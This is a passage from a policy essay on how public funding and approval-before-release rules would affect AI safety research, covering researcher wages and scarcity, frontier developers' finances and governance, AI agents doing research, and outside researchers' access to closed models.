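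CSIS argues that public and private research generally support each other, citing the government-funded AI programs of the 1950s to 1970s, which companies later built on. That history mainly concerns research that led to products. A developer with a new method for detecting deception in AI models has less to sell, and CSIS itself lists interpretability among the subjects that offer a single company little short-term return. Without a law or a customer that rewards safety, AI companies may not use the public research. An approval rule would give them a reason to use it, so public funding and regulation could do more together than either would alone.

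#### Higher wages

The main evidence for crowding out concerns researchers' pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of scientists grows slowly. When the American government spent more on research, scientists' wages rose, especially in fields close to defence. Goolsbee estimated that studies which ignored this had overstated the effect of public research money by 30–50%. Private companies had to pay the higher wages too, so each dollar they spent bought less research.

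Moretti and his co-authors found more jobs as well as more spending, so the two results differ mainly in how quickly they imply the supply of researchers can grow. The supply of AI safety researchers is still small.

### Money, people or access to models

A rule that makes companies spend more on safety will produce more research only if money can buy it. Cash doesn't seem to be the main limit for frontier developers. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, and its IPO raised another $81.3 billion. A $50 million public grant would hardly change what such a company can afford. The main limit on its safety work is more likely to be how much computing power and how many good researchers its managers are willing to take from other projects.

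An approval rule makes safety work necessary for revenue. Without one, a few people decide on a company's safety spending. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust meant to protect the company's mission can appoint four of its seven directors. But the founders can dissolve the trust if all seven founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to override the trust in a dispute over delaying a model for extra tests. The founders could also use their votes to protect safety research from impatient investors.

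Money matters more for universities and small nonprofit groups. They cannot borrow against future sales, and the computing for a single large experiment may cost more than a research group's yearly budget. Public funding suits them much better than an approval rule, under which they receive money only if a developer hires them.

#### If people are scarce

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research. Charitable funding may more than triple between 2025 and 2026. The number of experienced researchers cannot grow as quickly, because newcomers need training that only experienced researchers can provide.

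This could undo much of an approval rule's effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people can do safety research. Companies employ 600 of them at $400,000 each, and universities, nonprofits and governments employ the other 400. A new rule leads companies to want 300 more researchers, but only 100 newcomers are ready. The companies hire them and attract another 200 from the other employers by raising pay for all their researchers to $500,000. Their spending on researchers rises by 88%, from $240 million to $450 million, while the total number of researchers rises by 10%.

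The 200 researchers who moved might do more useful work inside a company, where they can study the best models. But half of the independent researchers would have left, including some the regulator needed to judge the companies' evidence. A government could reduce the problem by paying to train researchers for several years before the rule took effect and paying its own experts enough to keep them.

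The shortage is less severe for some kinds of work. Anthropic's transfer of product engineers in 2026 shows that developers can fill some safety jobs from their own staff. It is harder to find people who can choose a promising line of research on an unsolved problem and supervise others working on it. More funding could also increase the number of researchers, because people won't train for jobs that don't exist. Too little funding five years ago may be part of the reason researchers are scarce today.

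AI agents may ease the shortage further. By August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, by the company's own measure. If agents can also do safety research, a company could get more of it by buying computing power, and money would matter more than people. But 88% of the computing for agent-led research in the July sample did not count as safety work. Agents are speeding up both safety research and the development of the systems that research is supposed to make safe.

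#### If access is scarce

Outside researchers can download an open-weight model and study its inner workings. With the most capable commercial models, they can usually only send questions and examine the answers. Even with a large public grant, a university could not investigate why such a model made a particular choice unless its developer agreed to help.

An approval rule could make access to a model a condition of its release. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA access, but a secretive intelligence agency would be unlikely to extend it to universities. A law could instead require developers to admit independent researchers under strict security, with public money paying the researchers' salaries. Developers would then have to provide the access, which money cannot buy, but would not control the pay of the people looking for faults in their models.
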